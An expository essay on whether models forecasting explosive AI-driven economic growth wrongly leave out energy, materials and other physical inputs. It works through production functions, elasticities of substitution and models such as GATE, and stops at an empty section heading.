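# Physical inputs in forecasts of AI-driven economic growth

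## Output, growth rates and the physical inputs behind them

Economists measure an economy's size by its output, the inflation-adjusted value of all the goods and services it produces in a year. The usual measure of output is gross domestic product (GDP). Output in the United States grows by a little over 2 percent a year. Some economists and AI researchers think that artificial intelligence able to do most human work could raise that rate to 10 percent, 30 percent or more. *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (Davidson 2021), a report for the funder Open Philanthropy, defines the now common term "explosive growth" as growth of world output above 30 percent a year, about ten times the recent norm.

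Many of the models behind the high growth forecasts include only machines, workers and ideas. They leave out physical inputs, meaning energy, materials, land, and environmental services such as a stable climate, although real factories and data centres use all of these. Whether this omission makes the models' results unreliable is disputed.

### What a growth rate implies

Growth compounds, so output growing at an annual rate g is (1 + g)ⁿ times its starting level after n years and doubles in ln 2 / ln(1 + g) years. For low rates, the doubling time in years is about 70 divided by the percentage growth rate.

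| Growth per year | Doubling time | Output after 15 years (today = 1) | Output after 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 35 years | 1.35 | 1.8 |
| 5% | 14 years | 2.1 | 4.3 |
| 10% | 7.3 years | 4.2 | 17 |
| 30% | 2.6 years | 51 | 2,620 |
| 100% | 1 year | 32,768 | about 1 billion |

People judge growth rates badly and levels somewhat better, so the economists Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, recommend first estimating how much richer a country will be in 15 years, then converting the answer into an annual rate. Becoming twice as rich sounds like a lot, but it takes growth of only 4.7 percent a year. Becoming ten times as rich takes 16.6 percent a year, and another 15 years at that rate would make the country a hundred times as rich as it was at the start.

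The exercise is just as useful for physical inputs. If every dollar of output kept needing as much electricity as it does now, fifteen years of growth at 5 percent would require about twice today's electricity, and fifteen years at 30 percent would require 51 times as much. The ratio may change, but anyone who forecasts 30 percent growth for that long needs to explain either where the electricity would come from or why the economy could do without it.

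### Value, not tonnes or joules

The ratio can change because GDP adds up value. On the podcast Clearer Thinking, the economist Anton Korinek defined GDP as the total value of the goods and services that an economy produces. A village that sells 100 loaves at $2 and 10 haircuts at $20 has an output of $400. If the barber gives twice as many haircuts at the same price, output rises to $600 and the village needs no more wheat. If the baker sells twice as many loaves instead, output also rises to $600, but the village needs twice as much wheat. Output grows by 50 percent in both cases, so the growth rate alone can't be used to work out how much material or energy the village needs.

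New products further weaken the link between GDP and physical quantities, because statisticians must decide how to weight something that had no price the year before. Phil Trammell, an economist at Stanford, said in an interview with the research group Epoch AI that "real GDP is not a quantity." So no law of physics directly caps GDP growth. Physical limits apply to inputs such as wheat, and how far an economy can shift from goods such as bread to services such as haircuts is an empirical question.

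### The production function

A production function is a formula that gives output from the quantities of inputs used. A common textbook version is

Y = A · K^0.4 · L^0.6

where Y is output, K is capital (machines, buildings, software), L is labour, and A stands for the state of technology. Double both capital and labour and output doubles. Double capital alone and output rises by only 32 percent, because the extra machines have no extra people to work with them. Another doubling of capital costs twice as much as the last and again brings 32 percent.

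In competitive markets, where firms pay each input what its last unit adds, each exponent also equals the input's cost share, the part of total production cost that goes to pay for it. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) starts from a US economy in which labour receives 60 percent of income and capital 40 percent, which are the exponents above, though the paper's own formula is more elaborate. The paper also uses cost shares to calculate how much savings on particular tasks raise productivity across the economy. In its middle scenario for 2030, AI affects 30 percent of the tasks that people do, firms use it 40 percent of the times those tasks come up, and each use cuts the task's cost by 0.45 in logarithms, or about 36 percent. Multiplying these by labour's 60 percent share (0.6 × 0.30 × 0.40 × 0.45) gives a rise of about 3 percent in the economy's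 overall productivity.

Adding energy, E, to the formula with an exponent of 0.05 treats it as taking 5 cents of every dollar of cost. The formula then implies that an economy that loses 10 percent of its energy loses about half a percent of its output, which is believable. It also implies that an economy that loses half its energy loses only 3.4 percent of its output, which is much harder to believe. A cost share is a good guide to small changes. Korinek and his co-authors likewise say that the multiplication in their own calculation is an approximation, and they solve the model exactly for their more extreme scenarios. The effect of a large change depends on how easily one input can replace another, which economists express as the elasticity of substitution.

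Inputs also differ in whether investment can increase them. An accumulable input is one whose quantity can grow because output grows. A richer economy builds more machines, for example, and those machines raise output further. Land is the standard example of a fixed input. Labour has behaved much like one in modern times, since people no longer have more children when they have more money. Epoch AI's *Explosive Growth from AI* calls labour "likely the only key economic input" that cannot readily be scaled up along with the economy. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank critical of these models, describes the next step as labour dropping out of the formula if AI takes over the work, so that output depends on accumulable inputs alone. Growth then has no remaining constraint, provided that labour really was the only key input that could not be scaled up.

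Energy and materials do not fit neatly under either heading, but the distinction between stocks and flows helps to sort them. A stock is an amount at a given moment, such as the copper in the ground or the machines in a factory. A flow is an amount per unit of time, such as the sunlight reaching a field, a year's electricity, or GDP. Copper ore is a stock that mining runs down. A deposit that would last 100 years at this year's rate of extraction lasts about 55 years if extraction grows by 2 percent a year, and about 13 years if it grows by 30 percent. Sunlight is not used up in this way, but no investment can increase it. An economy that used 1 percent of the sunlight available to it would be using all of it after about 230 years if its use grew by 2 percent a year, or after about 18 years at 30 percent. Electricity is a flow from a stock of power stations, and an economy can build more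 power stations. A large part of the argument about AI and growth is about how quickly it can build them, and from what materials.

### Forecasts, scenarios and upper bounds

Numbers quoted for AI-driven growth can be forecasts, scenarios or upper bounds, though people who quote them often treat the three as rival claims. A forecast is what its author expects to happen, and events can prove it wrong. A scenario describes what would follow if certain assumptions were true, with no claim about whether they are. An upper bound is the fastest growth that some limit allows. For example, if a set of machines needs a full year to copy itself, an economy of such machines cannot grow by more than 100 percent a year, though it may well grow by only 2 percent.

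Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) surveyed 69 economists, 52 people from AI companies and AI policy, 38 "superforecasters" with a record of accurate prediction, and 401 members of the public for *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a study by the Forecasting Research Institute and the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago. Respondents gave one forecast all things considered and another that assumed rapid AI progress, with systems that surpass humans at most cognitive and physical tasks by 2030. The economists gave this rapid scenario a 14 percent chance.

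A bet can also serve as a forecast. Under the *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026), three people including the philosopher William MacAskill win if US output per head grows by at least 15 percent within a single year by the end of 2033, and Benjamin Moll and one other person win if it does not. The fast-growth side risks $60,000 to win $240,000, so it breaks even at a probability of 20 percent. Taking that side suggests that a person thinks the chance is above 20 percent, not that they expect such growth to happen.

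Korinek and his colleagues, writing for the AI company Anthropic, present scenarios that they say "are not predictions", and they give them no probabilities. Some outside reviewers thought the extreme case was better read as a thought experiment, according to Anthropic's plain-language version, *What will our economic future look like?* In that case, US output reaches $44.4 trillion in 2030, compared with $34.1 trillion in the modest case. A month later, EconoTimes published *Clark Says AI Could Lift U.S. GDP to $44 Trillion by 2030* (2026), though Jack Clark of Anthropic had offered that figure for "singularity-like conditions". The two figures probably come from the same scenario and are not independent estimates.

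A model's output is not necessarily its maker's forecast, either. *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (Cunningham, 2025) compiles published estimates of the extra growth from AI, which range from 0.07 to 30 percentage points a year. The top figure comes from GATE, a model of AI and the world economy by Ege Erdil and others at Epoch AI. But Cunningham quotes Erdil saying that he does not personally predict 30 percent average growth in the US over the next ten years, although the model yields it "with some reasonable parameter values".

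Moll and Imas quote Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, as giving a growth range of 10 to 15 percent. In an early 2026 interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast, *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, he said 10 to 20 percent, and worried that Silicon Valley might grow by 50 percent while most other places grew little faster than now. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness* that growth could reach 30 percent a year or more in the coming decade. The news site Axios, in *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (2024), found the essay useful but warned that it relies on "lots of speculation and projection".

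| Who and when | Kind of claim | Region and period | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Karger and colleagues, March 2026 | Forecast (group medians) | US, 2025–2029 | 2.4–2.5% |
| The same survey | Forecast (group medians) | US, 2045–2049 | 2.5–3% |
| The same survey, if AI progress is rapid | Conditional forecast | US, 2025–2029 | 3.3–3.7% |
| The same survey, if AI progress is rapid | Conditional forecast | US, 2045–2049 | 3.5–5.3% |
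| Moll and Imas, September 2026 | "Baseline", expressly not a forecast | Advanced economies, next 10–15 years | 4–5% |
| Korinek and colleagues, September 2026 | Three scenarios | US, by 2030 | under 2.5%; about 4%; 15% |
| Amodei, early 2026 | Informal expectation | No region or date fixed | 10–15% or 10–20% |
| GATE, March 2025 | Model output | World, by 2035 | 30% |
| Aschenbrenner, June 2024 | Stated possibility | The decade ahead | 30% and more |

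These rows differ partly because they measure growth differently. The 15 percent in Anthropic's extreme scenario is the growth rate reached by 2030, with little visible effect from AI until 2027, while the survey figures are five-year averages. But the forecasts still disagree beyond that. Respondents from AI companies and policy institutes, asked to assume that machines outperform humans at most tasks by 2030, forecast 5.3 percent growth in the late 2040s, and Amodei expects two to four times that rate. By contrast, Liu and McKibbin (2025) report in *Long-Term Projections of the World Economy* that conventional studies generally expect growth in world output per head to keep slowing.

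Karger and colleagues found that the forecasters they surveyed disagree about the long run mainly because they differ on what highly capable AI would do to the economy. They were testing Cunningham's argument that forecasters differ mainly on how capable AI will become. The production side of the models, including physical inputs, is therefore worth examining. But when the economists explained why growth would stay modest, they most often cited the slow and uneven spread of new technology. Limits on energy, chips and data-centre construction were one group of reasons among several.

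### Why a model might leave energy and materials out

Moll and Imas list the assumptions that must all hold for double-digit growth, and one is that no physical input is scarce. The IMF's *AI Can Lift Global Growth* (2026) says electricity generation and grid capacity are already "critical macroeconomic variables". A model that contains neither may still be sound, depending on why its makers left them out.

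Growth forecasts may assume that energy and materials expand with capital, since investment can add power stations and mines as it adds other capital. Korinek and colleagues explicitly make nearly this assumption, over a short horizon. Their model has a single capital good, whose quantity rises 3 percent above the path without AI for every 1 percent rise in the rent on capital. The model could reflect a shortage of transformers or gas turbines only through that one number. Testing such an assumption means examining how long a power station or mine takes to build, how much energy and material it requires, and whether the next one costs more than the last.

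They may instead reason that energy is a small cost, so even a large error about it would cause only a small error in output. The half-the-energy example shows why today's energy bill is not enough to tell whether this is right. The relevant evidence is what happened to output and prices when an input ran short, and estimates of how easily firms can replace that input.

Forecasters may also have overlooked a physical input, perhaps by using a formula that economists devised for growth of 2 percent, where energy supply mostly kept up. Adding the missing input to the model, with realistic limits on its supply, and running it again would show whether the omission matters. If forecast growth stays near 30 percent, the oversight did not affect the result much. The test has to specify a time horizon, because the limits operate on different timescales. The amount of copper in the ground is unlikely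 to limit US growth by 2030, but the number of power stations and grid connections that builders can finish by then might.

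## How models without physical inputs produce explosive growth

Growth models that contain only capital, labour and ideas normally produce steady growth of a few percent a year, but they produce explosive growth once investment can buy labour as well as machines. The most extreme results occur only when the enlarged workforce also does research.

### Why machines alone do not sustain growth

Take an imaginary country with capital worth 300, output of 100 a year and a fixed number of workers. It saves a quarter of its output, so it builds 25 of new capital each year, while 5 percent of its old capital, or 15, wears out. Its capital therefore grows by 10, or 3.3 percent. In general,

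growth of capital = s · (Y/K) − δ

where s is the saving rate, Y/K is output per unit of capital, and δ is depreciation, the fraction of capital that wears out each year.

With an exponent of 0.4 on capital, doubling the country's capital to 600 raises its output only to 132. It then builds 33 a year and loses 30, so its capital grows by 0.5 percent. Growth stops when capital reaches about 700 and output about 141, because replacing worn-out machines then takes everything the country saves. Economists call this diminishing returns to capital. Real economies have kept growing because technology has also made each worker more productive, by about 2 percent a year in rich countries since the Industrial Revolution, according to *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023).

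### When investment can buy workers

If the country now spends its savings on AI systems that can do any job a person can, labour becomes an input it can accumulate. Doubling its machines and digital workers together doubles its output. Y/K, where K now includes both, stays the same as the country gets richer, so growth no longer slows. Trammell and Korinek, in the September 2025 revision of their paper, write the simplest case as Y = A·K + B·L. They describe A as "how many machines a machine can build per year". The human contribution, B·L, soon becomes a negligible share of output.

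This makes growth permanent but not necessarily fast. If each unit of capital still yielded a third of a unit of output, the imaginary country would grow by 3.3 percent a year. To grow by 30 percent with the same saving and depreciation, it would need 1.4 units of output from each unit of capital. The world now gets about 0.24, based on the $110 trillion of output and $450 trillion of capital that Epoch AI uses as starting values for GATE. Explosive growth therefore requires AI to raise output per unit of capital nearly sixfold. How quickly capital can reproduce itself depends partly on physical factors. *The AI Industrial Explosion* uses US input-output tables to estimate that a fully automated economy would double in about a year.

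*Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) derives explosive growth from the low price of a digital worker. It starts from an estimate that the human brain performs the equivalent of 10^15 computer operations a second, and computing hardware with that capacity currently costs about $15,000. With a labour exponent of 0.7 and a saving rate of 20 percent, the paper's model of the US economy then grows by about 30 percent a year, ignoring depreciation and assuming no technological progress. Delays of a few years between investment and new capacity lower this rate only slightly.

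Growth in Erdil and Besiroglu's formula varies with the price of a digital worker raised to the power −0.7. If a digital worker cost $150,000, the same saving rate would give growth of 6 percent a year, and depreciation could cancel most of that. Erdil and Besiroglu regard a constant hardware price as conservative, and it is in the sense that chips have been getting cheaper. But a constant price also means that the billionth digital worker costs no more than the first, so the supply of chips, buildings and electricity has to expand as fast as demand. Physical inputs enter the calculation only through this price, which demand does not affect.

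### Adding ideas

A country that doubles all its inputs should double its output, because it can copy everything it already does. Asterisk's *The Great Inflection?* makes this argument and adds the economist Paul Romer's insight that ideas do not become scarce with use. Any number of people can use the Python programming language or Maxwell's equations at once. A second factory needs its own machines and workers but can use the first factory's designs, so an economy that doubles its machines and workers while also improving its designs more than doubles its output. Economists call this increasing returns. But the copying argument requires doubling *all* inputs, and a second factory also needs its own land, power and ore. Shortages of these inputs cannot limit output in a model that leaves them out.

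The size of the effect depends on how quickly research gets harder. In Erdil and Besiroglu's version,

Y = A · K^β

growth of A ∝ A^(−φ) · R^λ

where K includes digital workers, R is spending on research, φ measures how much harder new ideas are to find as technology advances, and λ measures how much extra research spending helps. An influential study by Nicholas Bloom and colleagues puts λ/φ at about 0.32 for the US economy. Doubling research spending, on that estimate, eventually raises technology by a factor of 2^0.32, or about 25 percent. If β is 1, doubling machines, digital workers and research together multiplies output by 2^1.32, which is 2.5.

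Each unit of input then yields 25 percent more than before. Since the economy invests a fixed share of its output, its inputs now grow 25 percent faster. If the first doubling of inputs takes 2.5 years, the second takes 2.0, the third 1.6 and the fourth 1.3. The whole infinite series of doublings takes only 12.6 years, though depreciation and delays in research would lengthen this. With constant returns, inputs would double five times in that period. With increasing returns, the formula gives infinite output on a definite date, a pattern called hyperbolic growth. No economy can produce an infinite amount, so something outside the formula has to stop this growth, and the formula contains no information about what that will be or when it will happen.

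Automating research alone would probably not produce explosive growth. Trammell and Korinek take λ/φ to be about a third and find that, if production still needed people, the extra research would not raise output enough to keep the loop going. It could still bring a burst of progress. They calculate that if software were as efficient as the brain, the Nvidia chips in use in early 2026 could run about 10 million virtual researchers, roughly the number of human researchers. They don't rule out an explosion from automating research alone, because they find much higher returns to research in semiconductors and AI software than in the economy as a whole.

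### What the models include

The oldest of the main models is in the economist Robin Hanson's *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence* (2001). When machines become able to replace people, growth jumps from 4.3 percent a year to 45 percent, so output doubles every 18 months. Hanson's inputs are labour, computers and all other capital, which includes improvements to land. He ignores depreciation and lets new capital start work at once, which speeds up growth. But his exponents add up to only 0.77, so doubling every input raises output by 71 percent. A fixed input such as land could explain a sum below 1, but Hanson doesn't name one. He chose the exponents to keep growth from accelerating without limit, and he regards the choice as conservative.

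Most of the fast growth in Hanson's model comes from the price of computers, which he assumes will halve every two years no matter how many computers people buy. If the price stays constant, his formula gives growth of 4.3 percent even after machine intelligence arrives, no faster than in the economy he started from. If the price halves every five years, growth is about 21 percent. A shortage of power or materials that slowed the fall in prices would therefore matter a lot in the model, even though neither input appears in it.

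Davidson's 2021 report draws on a range of growth models. In Erdil and Besiroglu's summary, it links the acceleration of growth before about 1900 to increasing returns, which weakened when population stopped rising with income. AI workers could restore increasing returns because their number can rise with income, as population once did. Davidson tentatively put the chance of explosive growth this century at 30 percent, given sufficiently advanced AI. Erdil and Besiroglu see about an even chance of widespread automation followed by explosive growth by 2100, and they list land and energy among the possible bottlenecks.

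Trammell and Korinek deal with natural resources most directly. One version of their model has a fixed input, which they call land, with an exponent of 0.05. Long-run growth equals the growth of technology divided by the share of income going to inputs that investment can't increase. That share is now about two thirds, most of it labour's, so technology improving by 1 percent a year produces growth of 1.5 percent a year. After full automation, only land's 5 percent remains, and the same technological progress produces growth of 20 percent a year.

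Trammell and Korinek think a hard resource limit is unlikely to constrain growth in the foreseeable future. Natural resources receive less than 5 percent of income, and the share isn't noticeably rising. Humanity uses energy at less than one five-thousandth of the rate at which sunlight reaches the Earth's surface, and rare-earth metals occur at low concentrations throughout the crust. These are good reasons to expect no permanent barrier at anything like today's scale, but weaker reasons to expect decades of explosive growth, since energy use that rose by 30 percent a year would exhaust a 5,000-fold margin in about 32 years. The low resource share is also limited reassurance, because Trammell and Korinek suggest that it has stayed low "only due to the ongoing development of resource-augmenting technology", meaning technology that gets more out of each unit of energy or material. An economy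 growing ten times as fast would need that technology to improve much faster too.

| Model | Main inputs | Treatment of physical inputs | What its authors say about them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hanson | Labour, computers, other capital, technology | No separate term | No discussion of energy or materials |
| Erdil and Besiroglu | Capital, human and digital workers, technology | No term in the main derivations | Land and energy are possible bottlenecks |
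| Trammell and Korinek | Capital, labour, technology | Fixed "land" in some versions | Hard limits unlikely to bind soon |
| *GATE* | Computing, human and AI workers, other capital | Optional fixed input, off by default; a heat limit on computing | Users can switch the fixed input on to see its effect |

### GATE, the most detailed model

Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) simulates the world economy using the same feedback loop. In the simulation, a planner who can foresee the results divides each year's output between consumption, ordinary capital and AI to maximize the value of households' consumption over time.

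AI spending buys chips and research into better chips and algorithms. "Effective compute" is the computing power of the chips multiplied by the efficiency of the software. Under the default assumptions, a dollar of hardware can eventually do 100,000 times as much computing as at the start of 2025, and software can become 10,000 times as efficient.

The planner uses some of this compute to train AI and the rest to run it. More training makes more tasks automatable. Automation starts to spread when training reaches roughly 10^30.5 effective operations, and AI can do every task at 10^36.5. The largest training run in the model's starting data used 5 × 10^25. The figure for full automation is very uncertain, and Epoch AI gives a range from 10^33 to 10^41. Human and AI workers then share the tasks. The elasticity of substitution between tasks is about 0.6, so plentiful AI labour on some tasks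 only partly makes up for scarce human labour on others.

Building quickly costs extra in GATE. Under the default formula for computing, installing as many chips in one year as the world already has costs ten times their normal price, and a 10 percent addition costs about a third more than normal. The surcharge for ordinary capital is much smaller. Adding 30 percent to the world's stock of factories, mines and power stations in one year costs 15 percent more than building them at a normal pace, and adding 100 percent costs 50 percent more. Epoch AI bases this formula partly on British data from 1970 to 2000, a period with no building boom close to that size. Neither formula sets a minimum construction time, so a planner who pays enough can have a power station immediately.

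*GATE* (2025), the technical paper, lists energy limits and heating of the environment among the model's constraints. The model represents both as a ceiling on total computing. By default, computers can use up to 1 percent of the energy that the Earth radiates in a year, which is about 100 times humanity's current energy use. This ceiling guards against physically absurd results late in a simulation, but it does not account for whether builders can connect enough power stations by 2030. The paper also provides a fixed input that can stand for land or natural resources, but Epoch AI sets its exponent to zero by default, so it does not affect output. The model also assumes that AI workers can do physical tasks without robots.

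Potlogea and Ho (2025) report in *AI and explosive growth redux* that, with these settings, growth exceeds 20 percent a year once AI can do 30 percent of tasks, and passes 30 percent when it can do roughly 50 to 70 percent. The model puts the best level of AI investment for 2025 at $25 trillion, nearly a quarter of world output. It puts growth in 2027 at 23 percent, which Potlogea and Ho, who both worked on GATE, call "extremely unlikely" to prove right. They then made the model more cautious with three additions, none of which concerns energy, materials or construction time: uncertainty among investors, weaker incentives for research, and workers who cannot move out of automated tasks. With all three, growth is 12 percent when AI can do 40 percent of tasks, and it still becomes explosive around full automation.

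Potlogea and Ho worry that modellers who keep adding bottlenecks may end up forcing the answer they want. That worry is fair when the strengths of the bottlenecks are invented, but less so for power stations and mines, whose construction times and material needs people can measure. Setting an input's exponent to zero, which removes its effect on output, is also a modelling choice.

Two outside reviewers found different faults in GATE. The economist Ben Golub, in a review published by Epoch AI, praised its attention to physical limits and bottlenecks but thought that the fixed relationship between human and AI work could make its results fragile. He also objected to the idea of "accumulating" labour, arguing that firms accumulate algorithms, software and specialised equipment, but start or stop digital workers as needed. The distinction matters for physical inputs because equipment needs a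 site and a power supply. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, found the model much too cautious. He thought its assumptions amounted to ignoring superhuman AI, which might build chip factories far faster or bypass the existing supply chain.

Epoch AI warns that GATE is more useful for understanding the general dynamics of automation than for exact numbers. According to its documentation, the model probably predicts poorly near and after full automation. Growth above 30 percent appears in the later stages of automation, so the most quoted results are close to the range where Epoch AI trusts the model least. The simulations are better evidence that partial automation could speed up growth considerably than that growth will reach any particular rate.

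### Do returns have to be exactly constant?

Samuel Hammond, writing for the Foundation for American Innovation, calls explosive growth "a trivial consequence of these knife-edge dynamics". If the combined exponent on accumulable inputs is exactly 1, growth continues at a constant rate. If it is slightly below 1, growth eventually dies away, and if it is slightly above, output accelerates towards infinity. Nobody knows the exponent that precisely. Hanson's paper gives an example of this sensitivity. In a variant where technology improves with experience, lowering the exponent on human labour from 0.25 to 0.241 cuts the doubling time from 16 years to 13 months, and at 0.24 steady growth is no longer possible.

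Erdil and Besiroglu answer that the exponent doesn't have to be 1. New ideas can make up for diminishing returns to machines and digital workers as long as β is above 0.68, which is 1 minus the 0.32 from the research estimate. Hammond replies that 0.32 describes the past, and he expects it to fall towards zero as researchers multiply, unless there is a major breakthrough. He also doubts that increasing returns in one industry add up to increasing returns for the whole economy. A pizzeria may get more productive as it grows, but its customers eventually want hamburgers, and ideas about making pizza may not help make them.

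The long-run outcome depends on which side of 1 the exponent falls, as Hammond says, but over 15 years a small shortfall makes little difference. If technology doesn't change and capital initially grows by 30 percent a year, after depreciation of 5 percent, then with an exponent of 0.95 it is still growing by about 24 percent a year when the capital stock is 50 times as large. With an exponent of 0.68, growth at that size has fallen to 5 percent. How far the exponent falls below 1 therefore matters much more over this period than whether it does, and that depends largely on how much production relies on things that investment can't multiply.

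### Moll and Imas's five assumptions

Moll and Imas accept the mathematics. An ordinary textbook model with harmless-looking numbers, they write, can produce an AI-driven growth explosion. But Moll and Imas argue that double-digit growth within 10 to 15 years needs five assumptions to hold together:

1. Automation is fast and reaches the whole economy.
2. People keep spending heavily on the things that AI automates, which requires, among other conditions, that no physical input is scarce.
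3. Somebody buys the output, and firms invest to produce it.
4. AI-driven cyber incidents do not destroy economic value.
5. Technology grows explosively because AI automates research.

Results from the models suggest that this list may be too strict. Erdil and Besiroglu get 30 percent growth from cheap digital workers without any technological progress, so their result doesn't need the fifth assumption. In GATE, growth passes 20 percent when AI can do less than a third of tasks, but only with investment on a scale that nobody is attempting.

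The third assumption is harder to judge. Trammell and Korinek show that high returns to capital would normally keep people investing, and machines that firms buy to make more machines count towards output. Hammond objects that building ever more capital without enough final consumers leads to collapsing profits and waste, citing China's empty cities. The growth models don't settle this, because most of them assume that all output is used.

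Scarce physical inputs come under the second assumption because, as automated goods get cheaper, a growing share of spending can go to whatever remains scarce. *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, by Aghion, Jones and Jones, shows that essential tasks that are hard to improve can prevent explosive growth even when AI automates nearly everything else. In Trammell and Korinek's equations, using their estimate of research returns, growth switches from accelerating to slowing once natural resources take about a third of all income, compared with less than 5 percent today.

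## What one scarce input does to growth

Natural resources' share of income could stay low or climb towards a third, depending on how easily other inputs can replace the scarce one. A simple model of this is an economy that AI has fully automated, with one input that cannot expand, here called energy. Real economies can produce more energy, so a fixed supply is an extreme case, but it approximates what happens when energy supply grows much more slowly than everything else.

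### A scarce input with a constant cost share

Let K stand for everything that investment can multiply, including machines, buildings and digital workers, and let E stand for energy. Economists call a formula with constant exponents a Cobb-Douglas function. With a 5 percent share for energy, it is

Y = K^0.95 · E^0.05

Fixed energy slows growth in this economy a little but never stops it. If all three quantities are scaled to 1 today and K rises tenfold while E does not change, output rises 8.9-fold, so each unit of capital yields only about 11 percent less than before. If K rises a hundredfold, each unit yields 21 percent less than it does today.

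How much a scarce input limits growth depends on the size of its exponent. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (Bara 2025) uses the same kind of formula for an economy in which there are some physical tasks no robot can do. Its numerical example gives physical work an exponent of 0.5, so with a fixed workforce, computing power that grows by 20 percent a year would raise output by about 10 percent a year.

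But the constant exponent is a strong assumption. It means that energy stays at 5% of total costs however scarce it becomes, and that a millionth of today's energy could produce today's output, given enough machines.

### The elasticity of substitution and the ceiling on output

The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how much firms change their mix of two inputs when the relative price changes. If energy becomes 1 percent more expensive relative to machines, firms use about σ percent less energy per machine. If energy's relative price doubles and σ is 1, the Cobb-Douglas case, firms halve their energy use per machine, and their energy bill per dollar of machine costs stays the same. If σ is 0.5, they cut energy use per machine by 29 percent and the bill rises by 41 percent. If σ is 0.2, they cut it by only 13 percent and the bill rises by 74 percent.

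A production function with a constant elasticity other than 1 looks like this:

Y = [0.95 · K^(−r) + 0.05 · E^(−r)]^(−1/r), where r = (1 − σ)/σ

The 0.05 is energy's cost share at the start. If σ is 0.5, then r is 1, and with E fixed at 1 the formula shrinks to Y = 1 / (0.95/K + 0.05). As K grows, 0.95/K approaches zero and output approaches 1/0.05, or 20. No quantity of machines can push it higher. The same steps for any elasticity below 1 give

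maximum output = (1 / starting share)^(σ/(1 − σ))

The table shows the effect of a tenfold rise in K with energy fixed. The growth column assumes that K initially grows by 30 percent a year, net of 5 percent depreciation, which makes output grow by 28.5 percent at first.

| Elasticity | Output when K is 10 | Energy's cost share then | Output growth then | Ceiling on output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
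| 1 | 8.9 | 5% | 25% | None |
| 0.8 | 8.6 | 9% | 23% | 160,000 |
| 0.5 | 6.9 | 34% | 13% | 20 |
| 0.2 | 2.1 | Over 99% | About 0% | 2.1 |

All four economies spend 5 percent of their costs on energy today, so that figure alone cannot distinguish them. At an elasticity of 0.5, halving the starting share to 2.5 percent would double the ceiling from 20 to 40. Raising the elasticity to 0.8, with the share still at 5 percent, would multiply the ceiling by 8,000. If output could keep growing by 30 percent a year, it would reach the ceiling in under three years at an elasticity of 0.2, in 11 years at 0.5 and in 46 years at 0.8.

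Estimates of AI's own effect are just as sensitive to the elasticity of substitution. *Comment on Barnett 2025*, a forum post, discusses a calculation in which AI enlarges the remote workforce a thousandfold. Output rises 300-fold if the elasticity between remote and in-person tasks is 10, but only 1.5-fold to threefold if it is 0.5.

### The dispute over energy's weight

Economists and their critics have argued for half a century about how far other inputs can substitute for a scarce one, mostly without AI in mind. In 1974 Robert Solow, Joseph Stiglitz, and Partha Dasgupta with Geoffrey Heal published papers on economies that depend on an exhaustible resource such as oil. Solow used a Cobb-Douglas production function and found that a constant population could maintain its consumption forever with a finite stock of the resource, as long as capital's exponent was larger than the resource's.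 Stiglitz added population growth and technical progress. In his model, if the resource's share of output is 5 percent and population grows 1 percent a year, technology has to improve by only 0.05 percent a year to keep living standards from falling.

Dasgupta and Heal also considered other elasticities. If the elasticity is below 1 and there is no technical progress, each barrel of oil can support only a limited amount of output. A finite stock therefore supports a finite amount of output over all future time, and consumption must eventually dwindle to nothing. Mainstream economics thus had both a pessimistic and an optimistic result from the beginning. Solow himself wrote that the world could get along without natural resources if other inputs could easily replace them, a condition his critics tend to leave out.

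The more common argument for ignoring energy is that it makes up a small share of costs. If that share is 5 percent, 1 percent more energy adds only 0.05 percent to output. *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (2026) derives a similar rule for AI, in which a 1 percent improvement in AI's productivity raises GDP by 1 percent times the ratio of the AI sector's sales to GDP. Such rules hold only for small changes, and the elasticity of substitution determines how inaccurate they are for large ones. At an elasticity of 0.2, losing a tenth of its energy reduces an economy's output by about 0.6 percent, barely more than in the Cobb-Douglas case. Losing half reduces output by 13 percent, compared with 3.4 percent under Cobb-Douglas.

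The economist Nicholas Georgescu-Roegen, who brought thermodynamics into the field in the 1970s, thought the whole approach was mistaken. Production turns concentrated energy and materials into goods and waste. Workers and machines do the converting, so adding more of them cannot make up for a lack of energy and materials, and building the extra machines uses up more of both. His student Herman Daly compared the economy in Solow's model to a recipe for baking a cake with only a cook and a kitchen. Stiglitz replied in 1997 that economists designed such models to describe the next 50 or 60 years, not eternity.

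Georgescu-Roegen was right that substituting capital for energy must eventually run out, since physics sets a minimum amount of energy for melting steel or moving a train. But capital such as insulation and better motors can replace fuel until a process nears that minimum, and his argument doesn't establish how far this substitution can go.

Other critics tried to measure energy's importance directly. The physicist Reiner Kümmel fitted production functions to German, Japanese and US data and estimated that energy contributes several times as much to output as its cost share implies. He argued that firms cannot freely adjust their inputs because a machine can use only so much power, so prices don't reflect how much energy contributes to output. Robert Ayres and Benjamin Warr measured "useful work", the heat, light and motion that remain after conversion losses. This let them account for most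 US growth from 1900 to the mid-1970s without a large separate term for technical progress.

These estimates are somewhat suspect because capital, energy and output rose together for most of the twentieth century, which makes it hard for a statistical fit to separate their contributions. Causation also runs from output to energy, since richer people buy more of it. Steve Keen, Ayres and Russell Standish argued on more theoretical grounds in 2019 that energy belongs inside the capital term, and should have capital's exponent, because a machine without power produces nothing. If that exponent is 0.4, halving the energy that machines use cuts output by 24 percent.

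Keen's version gives energy more weight but still implies no ceiling on output, because it keeps the Cobb-Douglas form, in which the elasticity of substitution is 1. An input with a 5 percent share and an elasticity of 0.2 limits growth far more severely than one with a 40 percent share and an elasticity of 1. Energy can be cheap while it is plentiful and still be very hard to replace. Both camps have spent much of their effort on the exponent, although the elasticity matters more during rapid growth.

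### What the estimates show

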